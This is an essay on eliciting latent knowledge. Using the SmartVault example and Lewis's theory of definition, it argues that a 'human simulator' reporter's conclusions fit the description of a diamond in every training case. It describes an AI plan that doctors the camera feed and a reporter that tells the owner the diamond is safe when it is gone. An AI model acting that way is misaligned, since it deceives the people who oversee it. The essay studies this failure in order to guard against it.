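# Why a Model of Human Judgment Can Fit Our Description of a Diamond

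## The vault, the two reporters and the idea of a role description

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it has worked out about the world, especially facts its users can't check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem at length, proposes a series of solutions and shows how most of them fail. *ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center) describes the core difficulty as learning how the AI's picture of the world maps onto a human one.

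Such a mapping needs a standard of correctness. A natural one from philosophy is that a word applies to whatever fits what people say and infer using it. This standard is awkward to apply to a word like "diamond", because the model may contain both a quantity that tracks diamonds and a rival candidate that tracks what a person watching the camera would conclude about diamonds.

### The SmartVault

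The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together against even a very clever robber. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so the owner leaves that to an AI.

The AI chooses its actions by search. Its central part is a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Human judges rate the forecast videos, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The search then tries many action sequences until it finds one whose forecast rates well. The judges don't need to understand the plan, because they only judge whether its outcome looks good on video.

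A plan can end with the diamond on its pedestal, a convincing fake in its place, or an empty room and a doctored camera feed, and the forecast video may look the same in all three cases. More cameras help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because they want a method that works however capable the planner becomes, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unstable position.

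The problem looks soluble because the predictor predicts the video correctly. If a plan works by tampering with the camera, the predictor has to take account of the tampering to forecast what the camera shows afterwards, so the information must be somewhere in the predictor. Christiano and colleagues put "knows" in quotation marks when they first use it of the predictor. Their clearest case of a model that knows its answer is wrong is one that correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but answers that the event did not happen.

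Christiano and colleagues propose attaching a second output component to the predictor, the reporter, which reads the same internal computation that produces the video forecast and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. Training the reporter requires questions with answers that people can trust. Nobody has those for a sophisticated plan, so the training cases come from easy situations, in which a weak AI operates the actuators, people can follow everything from the video and the list of actions, and any tampering is obvious. A reporter that answers correctly in these cases might also answer correctly about plans that no human could follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, since the predictor already has to represent the situation and translating that representation into words may be the most natural way to answer.

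They also keep to questions with clear answers. For example, a thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the original has stolen it. They set aside puzzles such as whether it would still be the same diamond if someone replaced its atoms one by one with new carbon over many years. Let D = 1 if the diamond is in the vault and D = 0 if it is not.

### Two reporters with the same score

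Working out what the reporter might learn requires an assumption about how the predictor works inside, and Christiano and colleagues assume it uses a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or "nodes", connected by arrows, in which each node's probabilities depend on the nodes with arrows pointing to it. One node is the action sequence, two more are the first and second parts of the video, and the rest can be anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the first video and the actions at their actual values, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and reads off the second video. In this test case, people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. They see both parts of the video and the actions, infer the remaining nodes of their own net, and use the relevant nodes to answer a question.

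No real neural network is this tidy. But Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any possible situation where the method fails. A tidy situation counts, they argue, because it would be odd if a method worked on messy predictors but failed on an orderly one.

The desired reporter is the direct translator. For each node in the human net, it has a function that computes the node's value from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the human net has a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a node for every point (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that point. The function is then a simple loop that goes through the points, finds the diamond and sets the human node to the option that covers those coordinates, without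 using the video.

The example is easy because the predictor's nodes already have "diamond" as a possible value. For the general case, Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do and have no firm reason to expect such functions to exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds in some way to reality, so it should be possible to translate from the predictor's net to reality and from reality to the human net. They do not say how to recognise the right correspondence, which a theory of meaning would have to explain.

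The reporter they fear is the human simulator. It takes just three things from the predictor's net, namely the first video, the actions and the predicted second video. It then runs the human inference procedure on them and answers from the human nodes that come out. Write v₁ for the first video, a for the actions, v̂₂ for the predicted second video, and h for the procedure by which a person gets from a video and a plan to a verdict on the diamond. The human simulator's answer is then

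H = h(v₁, a, v̂₂),

where H = 1 means that the person would conclude that the diamond is there. D has no formula of this kind. It depends on the predictor's full account of the situation, which includes nodes that may leave no trace in any of the three arguments of h. Two situations with the same videos and the same actions can differ in D, and they cannot differ in H.

An appendix to the same work makes the contrast exact in a toy universe, John Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. The predictor there holds a probability distribution P over complete histories s of the grid. The inhabitants see much less. They observe only the total number of live cells in large blocks, 1,000 cells by 1,000, and from the way the totals change they infer objects such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. To give the probability that a glider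 is at a certain place and time, the direct translator adds up P(s) over every history in which the glider's pattern of cells is at that place and time. The human simulator computes instead

Σₛ P(s) · P_human(glider there | totals in s),

so that a history affects the answer only through the numbers an inhabitant would have seen.

The two reporters give identical answers on the training cases, because people judge the diamond correctly there, so H = D. They therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the human labellers occasionally make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator does not. The reporters give different answers when a plan interferes with the sensors and leaves no sign that an observer would recognise. Then D = 0 and H = 1, and the human simulator answers that the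 diamond is safe.

Both names are still in use, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem through them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training may yield the second kind of reporter even if the feedback during training is never wrong. It calls this reporter an "evaluation simulator" instead, because whatever marks the answers need not be a human.

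The predictor may already contain something like H. A model that forecasts videos with people in them needs some representation of human behaviour, and a reporter could use it. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on a reporter that builds its own model of human judgement, which they regard as harder to prevent. The difference matters little for what "diamond" refers to, because in both cases a value computable from the predictor's state equals 1 exactly when a person would conclude that the diamond is there.

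### Defining a word by its role

Christiano and colleagues also consider doing without the reporter and looking for the diamond directly inside the predictor. They point out that even if a single neuron seemed to represent the diamond, it might represent "a human thinks there is a diamond", and they suggest that its relationships to other neurons could rule this out. In another passage they imagine a predictor that works in terms of quarks. A person cannot specify which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but can specify that diamonds are rare, come from the earth's mantle and are hard and sparkly. The search is then for any function of the predictor's state that agrees with these facts. They acknowledge that the facts have to exclude the human simulator.

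Both suggestions identify a thing by its relations to other things. Philosophers have a precise version of this idea, which goes back to Frank Ramsey. In Ramsey's 1929 essay *Theories*, a scientific theory has a primary system of propositions, a secondary system that uses new vocabulary, axioms for that vocabulary and a dictionary that connects the two systems. Ramsey proposed that variables could replace the new words. David Lewis built a general method of definition on this proposal in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970).

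A small example will do to show the method. An electrician, looking into a kitchen that keeps losing power, tells the household:

1. The gremlin is in the wiring between the fuse box and the kitchen.
2. The gremlin trips the breaker when the oven and the kettle run together.
3. The gremlin gets worse after rain.

Nobody in the house has met "gremlin" in this sense, and the electrician has not defined it. Join the three sentences into one and put a variable in place of the new word: x is in the wiring between the fuse box and the kitchen, and x trips the breaker when the oven and the kettle run together, and x gets worse after rain. Call this T[x]. Anything that satisfies it is, in Lewis's vocabulary, a realization of the theory. The claim that something or other satisfies it, ∃x T[x], is the theory's Ramsey sentence. Lewis then defines the new word as a name for the one thing that satisfies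 the formula:

gremlin = the x such that T[x].

If the electrician opens the wall and finds a frayed cable, and all three statements are true of that cable and of nothing else, then the gremlin is the frayed cable. This follows from how the electrician introduced the word and what was in the wall, so the household has no further choice about it.

A theory can introduce several words at once, in which case the formula has several variables and is satisfied by an ordered list of things. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) has a detective explain a murder by telling a long story about X, Y and Z, and the audience then learns that they are Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis mainly wanted to treat words for mental states the same way. He collects the platitudes everybody knows about what causes pain and other mental states and what they cause in turn, treats the collection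 as a theory, and lets "pain" name whatever state occupies the place the platitudes give it. Such a collection is a role description, and whatever satisfies it is its realizer. We can write a role description for "diamond" in the same way, with clauses about what diamonds are made of and how they look.

The 1970 paper describes a case similar to the vault. Someone explains how a machine works by positing internal states, each with its own pattern of inputs, outputs and next states. Later, someone else obtains a complete account of the machinery. If exactly one set of physical states follows the pattern, those are the states the first theory was about. The method is appealing for ELK because the machine could be a trained predictor. Given a good enough role description and full access to the predictor, we could then discover which variable is the diamond.

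All of this depends on "wiring", "trips" and "rain" keeping their ordinary meanings while x varies. If they did not, the formula would rule out almost nothing. Lewis calls such words O-terms, and points out that the O does not stand for "observational". "Fixed terms" is plainer and avoids that misreading. A fixed term is any word that people understood before the theory was introduced, and it can be mathematical or causal, or refer to things that nobody can see.

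Suppose the household may state the electrician's theory using only words for what they can see and hear from the kitchen. The first sentence has to go, and the second shrinks to a remark about the lights going out when the oven and the kettle are on. Either a worn breaker or a damp socket in the garden might fit what remains. Lewis would not have been surprised if anyone who tried to interpret new terms in a purely observational language had trouble with multiple realizations. He could leave that problem to them, but it is harder to set aside in the vault, where the inputs to H are only videos and plans.

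If nothing satisfies the formula even approximately, then on Lewis's account the word names nothing, as with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. If the theory is only slightly wrong (say the rain has nothing to do with it), the word can name whatever comes nearest to satisfying the formula, provided it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. Sometimes two things satisfy the formula equally well. Rudolf Carnap, whose treatment Lewis was revising, let the new words name the parts of some realization or other, with nothing to settle which. Lewis found this arbitrary and held that the words then name nothing, because scientists can reasonably hope for theories that are true of only one thing. Adding clauses to a theory makes it less likely to fit two things but more likely to fit none.

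A role description can also contain inferences. According to what philosophers call conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning is its inferential role: the inferences that lead to claims containing the word and those that follow from them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives "brother" as an example. Understanding the word means being prepared to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". Broader versions of the view also count steps from perception into language and from language into action, so going from the sight of a glittering stone to "there is a diamond on the pedestal" would be part of what "diamond" means. Narrower versions count only steps between sentences. Philosophers also disagree about whether the role consists of the inferences people are disposed to make or the ones they ought to make.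 For example, a guard fooled by a good fake is disposed to infer that the diamond is there, whether or not he ought to.

Applying this to a predictor requires a way to check whether a variable satisfies a statement. Christiano and colleagues sketch a rough one. People know certain conditional probabilities, at least approximately, and a candidate variable passes if the predictor's probabilities agree with them. For example, people believe that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will very likely still be there at minute 11. Replacing "the diamond is in the room" with a candidate variable X gives the condition that P(X = 1 at minute 11, given X = 1 at minute 10) should be high. D meets this condition because diamonds tend to stay where they are. H also meets it, because a person who would conclude at minute 10 that the diamond is there would usually conclude the same a minute later.

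That D and H both satisfy one clause proves very little, because the description of a diamond has many more. But if H satisfied all of them, as D does, "diamond" would name nothing in the predictor on Lewis's rule. On Carnap's rule it would name either D or H, with no reason for it to be one rather than the other. We would need something beyond the description to favour D.

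## How much of the description of a diamond concerns observers

Rarity, hardness, sparkle and an origin in the earth's mantle, the facts that Christiano and colleagues mention, describe diamonds in general. The owner of the SmartVault needs a description of one stone in one place. What people ordinarily take "there is a diamond on the pedestal" to involve comes to something like ten clauses, in which "it" is the diamond:

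1. It glitters in good light.
2. A camera aimed at it shows a glittering stone.
3. People who look at the pedestal say that a diamond is there.
4. A jeweller's test confirms that it is a diamond.
5. It is crystalline carbon.
6. It scratches glass.
7. It stays put unless something moves it.
8. It is in one place at a time.
9. It explains why people and cameras see a diamond there.
10. It can be gone although everything looks the same.

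Clauses 1 to 4 are observer clauses because they concern appearances, measurements or reports. Clauses 5 to 10 are world clauses. No single clause is enough to identify a diamond. Graphite is also crystalline carbon but is too soft to scratch glass, and sapphire scratches glass but contains no carbon. Few people would think to write down clause 10, although anyone who has owned something valuable would accept it.

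The line between the two groups is not perfectly sharp. A diamond glitters because it bends light strongly and its facets reflect the light back, so a physicist could restate clause 1 without mentioning how anything looks. Clause 4 also depends on a physical property, since a common jeweller's tester measures how fast a stone carries heat away, but the clause concerns the result the tester displays. That result can be wrong. Moissanite (silicon carbide) conducts heat so well that many of these testers identify it as diamond.

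We can conclude little from the count of four in ten, because either group of facts could grow. The owner could add a second camera, a visitor's photograph and the insurance appraiser's opinion, and a mineralogist could add the stone's density and what it turns into when it burns. But most people know few facts like the mineralogist's, and they can keep adding facts like the owner's indefinitely.

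### Where the observer clauses come from

People learn the word "diamond" from rings, shop windows and pictures. A child who is shown a diamond sees it glitter, and from then on recognises other diamonds largely by their glitter. The child learns that diamonds are carbon years later, if at all.

Some teaching of this sort is unavoidable. A definition explains one word using others, as "bachelor" is explained using "adult", "unmarried" and "male". Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, point out that this can't go on forever. Some words must connect to the world more directly, or none would connect to it at all. The same holds for the fixed terms in a role description, such as "glass" and "scratch", which someone has to have learned from glass and scratches.

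Appearances may also stay important once the lesson is over. Devitt and Porter contrast a biologist's use of "echidna", which applies to animals with a certain ancestry or genetic make-up whether or not they have spines, with the everyday use of "water". People drank water and washed in it long before chemistry existed, and they may still care more about recognising it than about its structure. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, disagrees with Devitt and Porter about a good deal but also observes that people identify things every day by their superficial features. Practical interests in diamonds vary. A manufacturer of drill bits needs hardness but not glitter, while someone choosing an engagement ring wants glitter and usually also wants to know that the stone is real.

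Training a reporter adds another source of observer clauses, because the people who supply its training answers never handle the stone. A labeller may know that a diamond is a piece of carbon but can judge only by how the object on the pedestal looked. The labels would therefore depend on appearances even if appearances had no part in what "diamond" means.

That leaves open whether appearances are only evidence that something is a diamond or are part of what makes it one. No experiment has tested this directly for "diamond", but psychologists and philosophers have tested it for water, gold, tigers, salmon and rice.

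### Experiments on appearance and inner make-up

Most of these experiments use a story that Hilary Putnam told in the 1970s. On a distant planet called Twin Earth, a liquid fills the lakes, quenches thirst, and looks and tastes exactly like water, but it consists of a different chemical, which Putnam called XYZ, instead of H₂O. Most philosophers agreed that this liquid is not water. If other people agree, chemical composition decides what counts as water, and clause 5 would presumably outrank clause 1 for diamonds.

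Early results did not support the idea that inner make-up determines what people call a thing. In four experiments reported in *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994), 159 undergraduates estimated, among other things, how much H₂O is in various liquids, only some of which people call "water". Neither the presence nor the proportion of H₂O accounted well for which liquids have that name. Participants thought that tea was 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, yet salt water is a kind of water and tea is not.

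Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated the work in Italy and added a group of chemists, with between 20 and 26 people in most conditions. Laypeople estimated the average H₂O content at 69% for the waters and 51% for the other liquids, while chemists estimated 96% and 68%. The true average for the other liquids was about 76%, so liquids that people don't call water can still be mostly H₂O. Both groups also rated how typical each kind of water was and how central it was to human life, and these two ratings were closely correlated (0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists). Laypeople's typicality ratings were unrelated to their estimates of H₂O content. For chemists, adding the estimates to a model that already included centrality raised the explained variance in typicality from 65% to 67%, so professional training appears to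 make chemical composition part of the concept, but only a small part.

It's doubtful how much of this applies to diamonds. The linguist Barbara Abbott replied to Malt that tea may well be water with something in it, and that people call it "tea" because the more specific word is more useful. On that view, the percentages are evidence of how people choose names, but they are little evidence of what water is. The liquids in these studies are also mixtures, whereas people don't ordinarily think of a diamond as a stone that is partly diamond.

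*Water is and is not H2O*, by Tobia, Newman and Knobe, comes closer because it includes gold. The study gave 600 people recruited online a story about gold, tigers or water. In one version, the substance or animal on Twin Earth had the familiar appearance but a different inner make-up. In the other, both differed. Participants then chose among three statements, which for gold were that it is gold, that it is not gold, or that there is a sense in which it is gold but ultimately, considering what being gold really means, also a sense in which it is not truly gold. When the appearance was the same, the 391 people who passed both comprehension checks answered as follows.

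| Lookalike | Two senses | Is a member | Is not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

When the appearance differed as well, between 69% and 81% chose the flat denial.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that people apply two sets of criteria to such words, one for superficial properties and one for deeper causal ones. For gold, adding the first and second columns shows that 74% accepted some sense in which the lookalike is gold. Adding the first and third shows that 94% accepted some sense in which it isn't, and the wording of the two-senses statement favors that second sense. In a follow-up, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately on a seven-point scale. For lookalikes, the average was 4.73 for the half that affirms membership and 4.39 for the half that denies it. The midpoint is 4, so on average people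 agreed only slightly with each half.

Context also mattered. Another 456 people judged whether the lookalike was gold, a tiger or water, and were more willing to say it was when a town's regulations were at issue than when a university science department needed samples. Tobia and colleagues found the same shift with a more ordinary example, a laboratory fish that was identical to salmon in every observable way but had modified genes. People were more willing to call it salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. The 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, answered much like the 150 people who took part online. In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue for a similar view, that the conversation determines whether a word for a natural kind gets a descriptive reading or one that depends on the word's causal history.

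Twin Earth only tests what happens when a substance's appearance stays the same and its inner make-up changes. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, also tested the reverse. In one of their stories, a planet has a substance with the molecular structure H₂O that forms greenish lumps and is solid up to about 800°C. Across three experiments, ordinary speakers treated both appearance and underlying nature as central. They also judged a sample to be more or less a member of a kind depending on how similar it was to standard samples.

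Devitt and Porter accept the Twin Earth half of these results but object to the other half. An underlying nature is supposed to cause a substance's observable properties, so if the greenish lumps behave so differently from water, perhaps they do not share its nature. A participant who refuses to call them water may therefore still be relying on inner make-up. Devitt and Porter suggest asking instead about tigers that look strange because of the environment they grew up in, since the environment would explain their appearance.

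Diamonds provide real examples, so no invented planet is needed. Carbonado, a black, opaque form of diamond, does not glitter in any light, yet miners, drill makers and mineralogists call it diamond. A jeweller who sells cubic zirconia as diamond commits fraud, even though it glitters beautifully. In Tobia and colleagues' stories, a legal setting pushed people towards judging by appearances, but under jewellery law the inner make-up matters, no doubt because buyers pay for it.

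Later work has also cast doubt on the idea that these words have two senses. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*, published in 2023, presented 600 participants with samples that looked the same as a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and asked about them in three formats. The results did not support the prediction of two senses and were consistent with deep structure being the only criterion. In an older experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja, which Devitt and Porter describe, only 17% chose the answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", far fewer than the 68% who chose the two-senses statement about gold. The number of people who seem to have two concepts of a thing may depend quite heavily on how attractive researchers make that answer sound.

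Devitt and Porter's own experiments give reason for caution about the method in general. They had hoped to vindicate the view that descriptions play no part in fixing what such words apply to. Participants read that medieval naturalists had seen wildebeests, misunderstood what they saw, and described a scaly, bull-like animal with poisonous breath, the "catoblepas". Participants who had to choose between saying that catoblepas are wildebeests and saying that they don't exist split about evenly. When participants saw only one of these answers, large majorities agreed with it, whichever it was. Of those who judged the two contradictory answers one after the other, half accepted both. Devitt and Porter concluded that participants had no settled meaning for a word they had just learned. People already know the word "diamond", but familiarity doesn't guarantee agreement about hard cases. Hampton,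 Estes and Simmons, in *Metamorphosis*, found systematic differences between individuals' judgments when animals in a story changed their appearance and behaviour.

Martí doubts that quick answers to such stories reveal what people really think. In a later study by Devitt and Porter, a chef serves a synthetic seed that looks and tastes like rice and has the same nutritional content but a completely different genetic structure. Most answers were based on the genetic structure, but a substantial minority were based on the look and taste. Martí asks whether anyone who gave the minority answer would order the dish for a friend with severe allergies who can safely eat rice. Devitt and Porter also had to reword the story because several participants thought the question was whether the chef had behaved properly. Martí notes that it's hard to see what the chef could have done wrong if the seed was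 rice.

On balance, inner make-up seems to matter more than appearance to whether something counts as "gold" or "diamond", though appearance still has some weight for some speakers. This dispute matters less for the vault than one might expect. In all these stories, the superficial properties belong to the sample. The liquid on Twin Earth really is clear and quenches thirst. A convincing fake on the pedestal likewise has superficial properties of a diamond, and a speaker who uses "diamond" broadly enough might say that there is, in a way, still a diamond in the vault. An empty pedestal with a doctored camera feed is different, because nothing there glitters, scratches glass or has any other property of a diamond, superficial or deep. None of these researchers tested a comparable case, such as an empty dish and a film that shows gold in it. So even someone who defines diamonds entirely by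 how they look has to say that D = 0 in the empty room, where H = 1.

### Concepts that depend on a response

For H to be what "diamond" stands for, being a diamond would have to consist in what observers would report. There do seem to be concepts of roughly this kind. Philosophers call them response-dependent, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989 and that Philip Pettit and Crispin Wright took up in rather different ways. The usual formula is a biconditional:

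x is C if and only if suitable observers in suitable conditions would respond to x with R.

If a concept is response-dependent, anyone who understands it should be able to see that the biconditional holds just by thinking about it, without finding out how reliable anybody is. A competent gemmologist with a good laboratory would almost always judge a stone to be a diamond if and only if it is one. But that is because gemmologists are good at identifying diamonds, so it doesn't show that the concept of a diamond is response-dependent.

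Even then, one can ask why it holds. Wright's version of this question goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the acts are pious because the gods love them. The best judgements might determine what a concept applies to, or they might track something that is there anyway. The judges of a talent contest determine who wins, but if they guess which contestant is the tallest, their guesses don't determine the answer, even if they get it right every year.

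"Funny" is the easiest case for determination. Suppose a joke amuses no one, not even people who know the language, get the references, like jokes and are in a good mood. It would be odd to insist that the joke is funny anyway. (Some philosophers would say that a funny joke is one that merits amusement, which leaves a little more room for error, but they still explain funniness in terms of people's amusement.) An AI would have no better way to judge whether a joke is funny than to simulate a suitable audience. A human simulator therefore gives the right answer here, and a direct translator that searched the predictor for some further fact of funniness would not find one.

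"Red" is harder to classify. According to one tradition, being red is just looking red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. According to another, redness is a physical property of surfaces, the way they reflect light, and human vision detects it. Pettit combines parts of both views: how things look to us determines which property "red" stands for, but surfaces have that property whether or not anyone is looking. People could therefore learn a word entirely through their own responses and still use it for something that doesn't depend on them. The same could be true of "diamond" when a parent teaches the word by holding up a ring.

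"Red" also shows how much depends on viewing conditions. A white rose looks red in a photographer's darkroom, but it isn't red, because a darkroom lamp isn't suitable light for judging colour. The human simulator ignores this and answers from the footage even if the footage is misleading. If a plan undetectably tints the camera feed red, a person watching will conclude that the white rose on the pedestal is red, and the simulator will give the same answer. To get the colour right, it would have to work out what the person would see standing next to the rose in daylight, which is a different calculation and needs information that may not be in the video.

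A chair is comfortable if people of ordinary build would feel at ease after sitting in it for an hour or so, and there is probably nothing more to its comfort than its tendency to produce that response. But the response has to come from people who sit in the chair. Viewers who see a deep leather armchair on video will confidently call it comfortable and may be wrong about the springs. A simulator of sitters would therefore be right about whether the chair is comfortable, while a simulator of viewers would only be right about what viewers say.

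For "poisonous", the response is illness rather than an opinion. A mushroom is poisonous to humans if eating it would make normal humans ill, which fits the biconditional with illness as R. People's beliefs about the mushroom don't affect whether it is poisonous. Death caps reportedly taste pleasant, and symptoms usually take at least six hours to appear, so everyone at a dinner could agree after eating them that they were fine. Determining whether they are poisonous would require simulating their effect on the guests' livers.

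The meaning of "diamond" includes no human response of either sort. There were diamonds in the mantle more than a billion years before there was anyone to admire them, and they would be the same if human eyes couldn't see them glitter. We can write a biconditional saying that something is a diamond if and only if gemmologists would judge it to be one, but its truth depends on how good gemmologists are, which people found out by checking their verdicts against the chemistry. Judgements about diamonds therefore track facts that don't depend on the judges, and a simulator of the judges, however faithful, repeats all their mistakes.

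Clause 9 supports the same conclusion. People say there is a diamond on the pedestal because there is one. If its being a diamond were only a matter of people's readiness to say so, the explanation would only be that people say so because they are ready to. Johnston used this kind of argument more generally against response-dependent accounts of concepts that we use to explain our responses. Pettit and Peter Menzies replied that a disposition can explain its manifestations, as when a glass breaks because it is fragile. The dispute is a real one for colours, but the reply doesn't help much for diamonds because a better explanation is available. People see a diamond because the stone is a cut piece of crystalline carbon that sends light into their eyes.

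### The observer who is never wrong

A defender of the response-dependent reading can appeal to ideal observers instead of actual ones. The people watching the footage may misjudge a clever plan, but an ideal observer would not. On this view, x is a diamond if and only if an ideal observer would judge it to be one, so an AI that simulated this observer would always answer correctly.

The argument now depends on what "ideal" means. An ideal observer could be one who has whatever it takes to be right about diamonds. The biconditional is then certainly true and knowable by reflection, but so is the same biconditional for prime numbers or for the number of atoms in Neptune, and no one thinks that the number of atoms in Neptune depends on our judgment. For this reason, Wright rules out whatever-it-takes conditions and requires a substantial specification of what makes an observer and a situation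 suitable. Such conditions also create a practical problem, because anyone building a simulator of this observer would need a way to tell when the simulator was right about diamonds, and would therefore already need D.

Suppose instead that the defender specifies the conditions as perfect eyesight, daylight, unlimited time and a thermal probe. The observer could still be wrong, because moissanite passes the probe's test. The defender can add a test that moissanite fails, but somebody may then find a material that passes that one too. After enough rounds, the list might exclude every fake that anyone will ever make, but that would be an empirical discovery about fakes and tests, and the observer would still be tracking whether the stone is a diamond. The defender can't avoid this problem by adding that nobody has swapped the stone or interfered with the instruments, because Wright also requires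 that whether the conditions hold be independent of the facts about the concept in question. "Nobody has replaced the diamond with something else" clearly fails this requirement, since whether it holds depends on whether the stone is still a diamond.

The most generous version gives the observer everything the predictor has. Write s for the predictor's complete state. The ideal verdict is then

H* = h*(s),

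where h* is the judgement of a perfectly careful person who understands all of s. Unlike H, this verdict isn't limited to what the videos and the plan reveal. In the empty room with the doctored feed, this observer can see from s that the pedestal is bare, and H* = 0. That seems to be the right answer, but a reporter that computed H* would be doing the direct translator's job and would no longer be the human simulator. Nor has anyone explained how h* works. Before the observer can give a verdict, the observer has to know which part of s is about the diamond.

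## How the human's conclusion fits the description in every training case

The role description is supposed to identify which part of the predictor's state is about the diamond, so we need to know what else in the predictor fits that description. H, the human's conclusion, fits it very well.

### One clause at a time

The ten clauses describe a stone, but D and H are yes-or-no variables, so each clause must be reworded slightly. "It is crystalline carbon" becomes "when X = 1, there is crystalline carbon on the pedestal". This is true if X is D. It is also true in every training case if X is H. People judge those cases correctly, so whenever they would conclude that the diamond is there, its carbon is there too. "Carbon" has its ordinary meaning in both versions.

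The human's conclusion also satisfies the other world clauses. If a mechanical arm drags the stone across a window pane in a training case where H = 1, the pane gets scratched, because the stone is a diamond. The clause about being in one place at a time needs a variable whose values are locations, and people's conclusions about location satisfy it because people don't conclude that one stone is in two places. The observer clauses are even easier to satisfy. People say that a diamond is there when H = 1 more or less by definition, and if a jeweller tests the stone on camera, people take the result into account.

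A general argument covers all of these. Let F be any condition stated in the fixed terms, such as "there is carbon on the pedestal" or "the camera shows something glittering". D = 1 and H = 1 pick out exactly the same training cases, so, counting frequencies over those cases,

P(F | H = 1) = P(F | D = 1) and P(H = 1 | F) = P(D = 1 | F).

The left-hand equation covers what people infer from there being a diamond, and the right-hand one covers what they accept as evidence for it. A clause that mentions the variable at several times or places makes no difference, because D and H agree at each one. A longer description doesn't help either. The owner could add the stone's density (about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre), its refractive index and a hundred other facts, but each would hold as often for H as for D.

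We can't tell from frequencies whether clauses 9 and 10 hold, because frequencies don't show whether a variable explains the camera image or is only correlated with it, or whether the diamond could be gone in a case nobody recorded.

The equations also hold only for training cases. In the empty room with the doctored feed, H = 1 but there is no carbon on the pedestal, so H fails clause 5. With access to the predictor's variable for carbon, a program could check clause 5 without human labels, on millions of plans that no person understands, and discard H when the clause failed. This would be a very good answer if we already knew which of the predictor's variables represents carbon.

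### Every word at once

"Carbon" is in the same position as "diamond". People have a description of carbon too, and something in the predictor has to fit it. Lewis's method allows for this, since one theory can introduce many words together. Write the owner's whole description as

T[x₁, …, xₙ; o],

where the x's replace "diamond", "carbon", "glass", "robber" and so on, and o is whatever the fixed terms describe. Suppose that the fixed terms cover only sensor data and people's reports. For each word, let hᵢ(o) be what a person would conclude about the matter after seeing o. So "diamond" gets the person's conclusion about diamonds, "carbon" gets the person's conclusion about carbon, and "robber" gets the person's conclusion about robbers.

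Assume that the person's conclusions respect the person's own description. Anyone who concludes that there is a diamond on the pedestal also concludes that there is carbon on it, and that the stone would scratch glass. Then

T[h₁(o), …, hₙ(o); o]

is true for every o, and not only for the training cases. In the empty room, the person concludes that the diamond is on the pedestal, that it is carbon and that no robber has been near it. These conclusions fit one another and they fit the footage. Clause 5 ruled out H while "carbon" meant carbon, but once "carbon" stands for what the person would conclude about carbon, H satisfies the clause again.

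The correct interpretation can fit the owner's description less well than the owner's conclusions do. Suppose the owner believes that fire can't destroy a diamond, although diamonds burn in oxygen at about 800°C. If a plan sets the vault on fire and the diamond burns, the true values of "diamond" and "fire" violate the description, but the owner's conclusions still satisfy it, because an owner who watched the stone burn would decide that it had been a fake. Lewis let a word name whatever comes closest to satisfying a slightly false theory. Here the closest match is the owner's own conclusions, which satisfy the theory exactly.

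People are often unsure, which complicates the argument. Suppose the diamond has disappeared and exactly one of three guards took it, each with probability one third. A reporter that gives the likelier answer for each guard separately will say that all three are innocent, which contradicts the assumption that one is guilty. A reporter can avoid this by choosing one complete story that the person would find possible and answering every question from it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes such a reporter as a counterexample to some of the 197 proposals the centre received when it offered prizes for training methods. These proposals would reward a reporter for giving varied answers, since a human simulator can't answer differently when the footage is the same. The reporter in the counterexample uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds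 the person considers possible. Its answers then vary between situations with identical footage, but the variation has nothing to do with where the diamond is.

The argument also works for probabilities. Let P(o) be the predictor's probability for the data o, and let P_h be the person's probabilities. The human simulator gives the words and the data the joint distribution

Q(x, o) = P(o) · P_h(x | o).

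If each observation occurs as often as the person expects, so that P(o) = P_h(o), then Q equals P_h(x, o). Q then exactly matches every conditional probability the person believes in, including those that connect diamonds to carbon. Christiano and colleagues give the same two reasons for the simulator's consistency: it searches for stories that contain the relationships people expect, and the observations do have the correlations people expect. When the data don't match the person's expectations, the fit is imperfect, and Christiano and colleagues base one of their proposed consistency tests on this mismatch.

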